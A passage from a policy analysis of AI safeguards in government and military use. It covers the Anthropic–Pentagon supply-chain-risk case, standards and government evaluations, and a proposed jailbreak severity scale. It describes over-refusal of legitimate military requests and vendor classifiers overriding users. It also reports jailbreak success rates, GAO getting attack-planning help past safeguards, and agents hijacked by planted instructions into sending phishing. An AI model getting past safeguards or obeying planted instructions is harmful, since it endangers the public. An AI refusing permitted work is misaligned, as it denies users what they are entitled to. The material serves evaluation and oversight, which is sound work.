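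The designation went further than cancelling a contract would have, because it also stopped other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that defence contractors could still use Claude for unrelated business. He also wrote that operational decisions belong to the military, and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

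The government saw the exceptions as a matter of trust. At a hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and growing hostility in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### What a vendor can do to a deployed model

The law that Hegseth used covers threats such as sabotage and manipulation, so it mattered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic told the court in April that it couldn't. Axios' *Anthropic* reported the company as saying that it had no visibility into the deployed model, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test each model before installing it.

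If that is right, Anthropic had no working account controls on the classified network and couldn't update a classifier there. Its two prohibitions depended on the contract and on whatever the model had learned in training, and the department could have broken the contract without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic was therefore much less of a sabotage risk, and its restrictions were weaker, than the public argument suggested.

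That does not resolve the government's worry, however. A model can behave unexpectedly without anyone interfering with it, and the developer can change its behavior with each new version. Testing before installation would catch an obvious new refusal but might miss one that appears only in rare situations, such as an actual operation.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the basic term, and said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits by running its own classifiers, keeping security-cleared staff involved, and providing the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those on board a drone).

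OpenAI kept a technical means of blocking the military's requests, while Anthropic said that it had none. OpenAI's arrangement therefore exposes the Pentagon to a greater risk of a vendor interrupting an operation. The Pentagon's choice makes more sense if it cared more about who had the final say under the contract, or how far it trusted each company. OpenAI published only extracts from its contract when it announced the deal. The full contract would show whether the Pentagon can override a classifier, and what happens if one blocks an urgent request that both sides consider lawful.

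### Three ways to enforce a limit

A contract term, the model's training or classifiers that the vendor runs can limit military use. These three kinds of limit differ most in what happens during an operation.

| | Contract term | Trained refusal | Vendor-run classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop a use as it happens | No | Sometimes | Yes, if it recognises the use |
| Needs access to the conversations | Only to discover a breach | No | The software does; the vendor's staff may not |
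| Vendor can change it mid-operation | Not on its own | Only by supplying a new model | Yes, if it can reach the network |
| Who can remove it | The two parties together | Anyone able to retrain the weights | Whoever controls the servers |

The ban on mass surveillance is one example. An analyst on a classified network might upload a million phone records and ask the model to find people who often travel together. The records could come from a foreign army or from residents of Ohio, and the text may look the same in both cases. Neither the model nor a classifier can tell which unless the data contain a clue. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context applies here, and secrecy hides even more of the context than usual.

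The contract term fully covers this case because it refers to what the analyst is actually doing. The vendor can't see that either, though the analyst's superiors, the department's lawyers and inspectors, and members of Congress with the right clearance can see it. A contract term that gives an independent inspector access to the logs would probably do more to enforce this limit than another classifier.

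Technical limits are better suited to preventing autonomous weapons. OpenAI's cloud-only condition means nobody can put the model inside a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link. But a model in a data centre can still produce a list of targets that another program then acts on. To prevent that, someone would have to restrict the model's tools. For example, its output could go only to a screen where an officer must approve each target, with no connection from the model to the weapon. The Pentagon controls those tools and connections. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may also stop reading them carefully, as can happen with Claude Code's permission prompts.

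Training works without a connection or a vendor, but it is the least predictable of the three. For example, a model trained not to help with surveillance may refuse to help find a kidnapped soldier.

### The case against relying on a vendor's discretion

Even accurate classifiers would sometimes block legitimate military work. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest classifier design, a headquarters that sends 20,000 requests a day would have ten refused. The real number could be much higher, because military requests look far more like attacks than ordinary traffic does. A refusal can also be more serious than in civilian use, since a pilot waiting for a route around air defences can't try again later.

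The government also objects to giving a vendor authority over military decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a programme, but neither can remove an AI company's board. "Mass surveillance" also has no precise agreed meaning, so whoever interprets the term decides what the military may do. A vendor with that power could adopt a stricter interpretation in the middle of a war. Other suppliers don't normally have this kind of say over how the armed forces use their products.

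This is a strong case for refusing to sign a contract that leaves such decisions to the vendor, but a much weaker one for barring other defence contractors from using the vendor's product. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. It objected that Hegseth had used a law aimed at hostile saboteurs against a company that had disagreed with him openly. Swingle replied at the hearing that the department had needed to act quickly. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude are hard to reconcile with an urgent threat of sabotage, though removing a widely used tool overnight could also do damage.

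A contract that allows "any lawful use" also protects people only as well as the law does. If no statute clearly forbids an agency from buying location data and having an AI system search it, the contract won't either. Anthropic's exceptions were partly an attempt to cover such gaps. It would be better for Congress to close them, since a statute would bind every vendor and agency, but a company deciding what to sell this year can't count on Congress to pass one.

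In one technically possible compromise, the vendor's classifiers would alert an inspector general who is independent of the commander, instead of blocking the request. The military would keep control of the operation, and someone with access to the facts would learn about a possible breach. Like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, this would be weak if the people receiving the alerts were part of the problem, so the inspector's independence would matter a great deal.

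### The rulings so far

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation made under an older defence procurement law, and the government appealed. The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

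That court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) noted that the judges were far more sympathetic to the government than Lin had been. Under the two courts' rulings, Anthropic couldn't take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working for other agencies.

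At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in early June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

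On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its staff or contractors, was a national-security risk covered by the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

If unpredictability and distrust are enough to make a vendor a supply-chain risk, the law could reach almost any AI vendor, because every large model is somewhat unpredictable and every major commercial model has trained refusals. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is fair. A vendor that wants to stay eligible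 now has a reason not to tell the Pentagon about limits it wants to keep.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) described a rehearing as likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, a civilian agency can buy Claude at a 40% discount while a defence contractor can't use it on a Pentagon contract, even if both would be running the same model with the same safeguards.

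## Technical standards and government testing

A government that writes safeguards into a contract still needs to find out whether they work. It can ask for a certificate that the vendor follows a technical standard, or it can test the product. Either kind of evidence can be sound and still concern a different layer of the system from the one the buyer relies on.

### What four standards examine

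The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers a company's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for building or using AI. An auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses measures against them and reviews the results. This kind of audit works well for some failures. In May 2025, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on an unauthorised prompt edit, which it said had circumvented its review process. An auditor could find such an edit by comparing the change log with the approvals.

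An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much weaker evidence about the safeguards themselves. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the standard alongside a "system card" that records a product's limitations and the flaws its maker has fixed. The impact assessments that the standard requires depend on that kind of information.

AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse from the US standards agency NIST, takes the model as its starting point. Its title refers to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also help someone do serious harm. The draft advises developers to work out how people could misuse a planned model, measure its dangerous abilities, and release it only with adequate safeguards. Besides training, these safeguards can include filters and limits on access.

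China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 applies to a "generative artificial intelligence service" offered to the public. It grew out of a 2024 technical document that required safeguards at several layers. Providers had to clean their training data, screen users' messages with keywords or classifiers, and suspend users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. They also had to show that the service refused at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary ones. Few other rules limit over-refusal. But many of the forbidden questions are about politics, and a fixed list of questions is a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks.

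NIST also has an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST says the aim is AI that "can function securely on behalf of its users" and can work with other systems. Related NIST work covers how to identify an agent and authorise what it does. The initiative is the only one of the four that is mainly about tool permissions, and it is at an early stage.

| Instrument | Assumed layer | A failure it could miss |
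|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None; it covers the organisation that chooses the safeguards | A well-documented classifier that misses half of all attacks |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Weights, plus the developer's own filters and access limits | A deployer's careless system prompt |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The whole public service, including classifiers and accounts | Weights that someone downloads and runs elsewhere |
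| NIST's work on agents | Tool permissions and the agent's identity | A harmful answer that uses no tool |

### How the same weights produce different results

In the invented example at the start, five of 1,000 harmful requests (0.5%) got past the finished product, and 100 (10%) got through with the classifier off. If the model were also trained not to refuse, close to 100% would get through. The first figure is correct for a customer, the second for a company that runs the model without the classifier, and the third for an attacker who has a copy of the model.

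Even a harmless system prompt can change a test score. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), ran maths tests on the Chinese open-weight model with a prompt from the developer that specified the answer format. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

Testing the whole product shows most realistically what a customer can get, but it can hide why a safeguard failed. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced usable information for planning an attack in under 12 hours. All four reacted to the prompts, but GAO got past their safeguards with common techniques.

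This is good evidence that the products failed as a whole. But GAO's summary table combines refused requests, removed answers and suspended accounts in a single row, and marks every platform "yes". A company whose model refused but whose account monitoring detected nothing would get the same mark as one that suspended the tester's account, although the two companies would need different fixes.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

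CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek came out in September 2025, after several governments had banned the company's app. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4), which testers compared on 19 benchmarks. They ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights locally instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

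With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This suggests that if an organisation downloads R1-0528 and adds no filters, the model will comply with most such requests from anyone who uses the technique.

CAISI's test doesn't show how DeepSeek's app would have behaved. Any filters that DeepSeek runs to satisfy Chinese rules on public services stay on its servers, so CAISI's copy of the model wouldn't have had them. The gap of 86 percentage points also doesn't measure a difference in training alone. Anthropic doesn't release Opus 4's weights, so outside testers have to use a hosted service, which may have its own classifiers. The announcement doesn't state whether any were on. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, but the announcement gives no separate figure for it.

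CAISI described V3.1 as DeepSeek's best model but R1-0528 as its most secure, so a buyer who chose V3.1 for its performance would have got weaker security than the headline figures suggest.

Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with. How serious this is depends on the base rate. If agents built on the American models followed such instructions 0.1% of the time, the rate for R1-0528 would be 1.2%, a modest problem, but if they did so 5% of the time, it would be 60%. Some hijacked agents sent phishing messages in CAISI's simulation, though the damage in practice would depend on which tools an agent had.

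CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Of its findings, this one applies most clearly to self-hosted copies, because CAISI ran the weights itself and the slant therefore probably came from training.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but its results don't support a conclusion about foreign models in general. GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, withstood every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried in 2026.

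### A better-documented test

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is much clearer about what the testers ran. It separates "model-level" safeguards, which are in the weights, from "system-level" ones such as classifiers. CAISI used versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards off to measure hacking ability, and the publicly available versions to measure resistance to misuse. All the models kept their trained refusals in both tests.

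On a test of models' ability to write exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. As in the Kimi K3 tests, only the score of the open model, GLM-5.2, is close to what an ordinary user could get.

The report also shows how much the wording of a test affects the result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused. A regulator who saw only the first test would think the refusal training worked well against hacking.

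CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. It also warned that the model could be easier to misuse than these tests show, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the export restrictions on Fable 5, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and this section of the order creates no licensing requirement.

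The order doesn't mention testing safeguards. That is defensible for deciding which models to cover, because if the NSA tested products with their classifiers on, a developer could avoid coverage by making the classifiers very strict during the test and loosening them later.

Whether a product is ready for release, however, depends on its safeguards. The 30 days of access would allow time to test them. Anthropic promised in June to give government partners early access to both its models and its safeguards, so that they could test them before a broad release. But the order wouldn't require other developers to do the same.

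Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. The government could also publish the configuration it tests without revealing the questions.

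### A framework the public can't read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from people who attended White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, models stay in high-security environments that log who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Models submitted that late should be more likely to have their safeguards in place, but no requirement to test those safeguards has been reported so far.

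The framework excludes open models, so it assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights. The case for testing before release is stronger for open models, because a developer can't recall them.

A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that it gives defenders time. AISI found recent open models about four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If trusted partners use a closed model to find and fix flaws in important software, they have some months before anyone can download a model of similar ability. This works only if the defenders work quickly and the gap lasts, and the gap would close if a leading developer published the weights of its best model.

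The government has resisted publishing even the general terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classifies the threshold but not the framework, and quoted an official who defended keeping unclassified material private. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that all 60 pages it had found were exempt from disclosure. The pages included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which the government claimed a national security exemption, among others.

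The list of withheld records includes messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release, so the government has already put at least part of the process into practice. But in August, the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Scoring a jailbreak

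The dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 showed that companies and officials had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score has four parts:

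- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Assessors add the four scores to get an initial level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

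That last rule would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic says weaker public models could do everything the bypass allowed. If so, the bypass would score CJS-0, however easy it was to use. Officials who disagreed would have had to name a task on which the bypass helped an attacker more than those models could.

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This approach is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but it could lower standards across the industry. If two companies' models can both write the same dangerous exploit when jailbroken, and each company counts the other's model as an existing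 tool, both can report no capability gain. The draft doesn't make clear whether the comparison includes other models with their safeguards bypassed.

Adding the scores can also obscure how dangerous a jailbreak is. If the four parts count equally, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each, even though the first could help an expert carry out one devastating attack and the second might be a minor nuisance. Assessors can correct this by raising the level, but the result then depends on their judgement, and the draft doesn't require any assessor to come from outside the company.

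The discoverability score can also be too low. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0. But a criminal could find the same technique independently and wouldn't report it.

The scale covers only cybersecurity. It leaves out fraud and biological misuse, where Anthropic and OpenAI have some of their strictest classifiers. It also isn't designed for prompt injection, stolen logins or safeguards that someone has switched off, so a company could have an excellent record on the scale and still have weak account controls.

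So far the scale has had modest practical effects. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. It also said it would start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe class and have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The partners don't appear to have published a final version by early December, and OpenAI used its own severity criteria when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Software security has a widely used equivalent, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, maintained by an international association of security teams. Having a similar association maintain the jailbreak scale would answer some of the objections to letting companies design a scale that will be used to judge them.

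### What a test report should state

A regulator who wants to know which layer produced a result needs more than the model's name. The report should record at least:

- the exact version of the weights, any compression, and whether the trained refusals were intact;
- the system prompt, the software around the model, and the tools and credentials it had;
- which classifiers were on, their versions and thresholds, and whether a flag blocked the request or sent it to another model;
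- how the testers got access, including the type of account and whether they were exempt from suspension;
- how long the testers tried, how many attempts they made, and what they knew about the safeguards;
- who paid for the test and who could change the findings.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI published an assessment of "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813", apparently an August version. A reader who overlooks the suffix might treat the two as tests of the same model.

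The second evaluation also shows why the list should include payment. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings and that the fee didn't depend on them. CAISI took no money from DeepSeek, but it belongs to a department whose secretary used its 2025 results to declare that American AI dominates. Neither the fee nor the affiliation makes the measurements wrong, and a full account of the set-up would let someone else repeat them.

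Even a complete description doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Logging which safeguard stopped each request doesn't show this either, because the counts depend on the order in which the safeguards run. In the invented example, suppose the classifier screens the 1,000 requests first. It stops 950, the model declines 45 of the remaining 50, and five get through. The log would show only 45 refusals by the model, although it would have declined 900 on its own.

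Testers can avoid this by switching off one layer at a time:

| Classifier | Trained refusals | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.5% |
| Off | On | 10% |
| On | Off | 5% |
| Off | Off | About 100% |

A regulator could see from these four figures that losing the refusals would let through half as many harmful requests as losing the classifier. The developer would have to supply a version of the model without refusal training, which is a reasonable request because Anthropic and OpenAI have both used such versions in their own research. Adding system prompts, tools and account types would multiply the combinations, so testers would have to choose the ones that matter most for the product.

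Some of the test report should stay confidential, so the regulator could receive the full report and publish only the general configuration and the main results. The report should also list the changes that would make it out of date. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each AI safety flaw a standard identifier, as software vulnerabilities already have. If a test report listed the flaws the developer had fixed by the time of the test, a buyer could check whether the results came before or after a particular repair.
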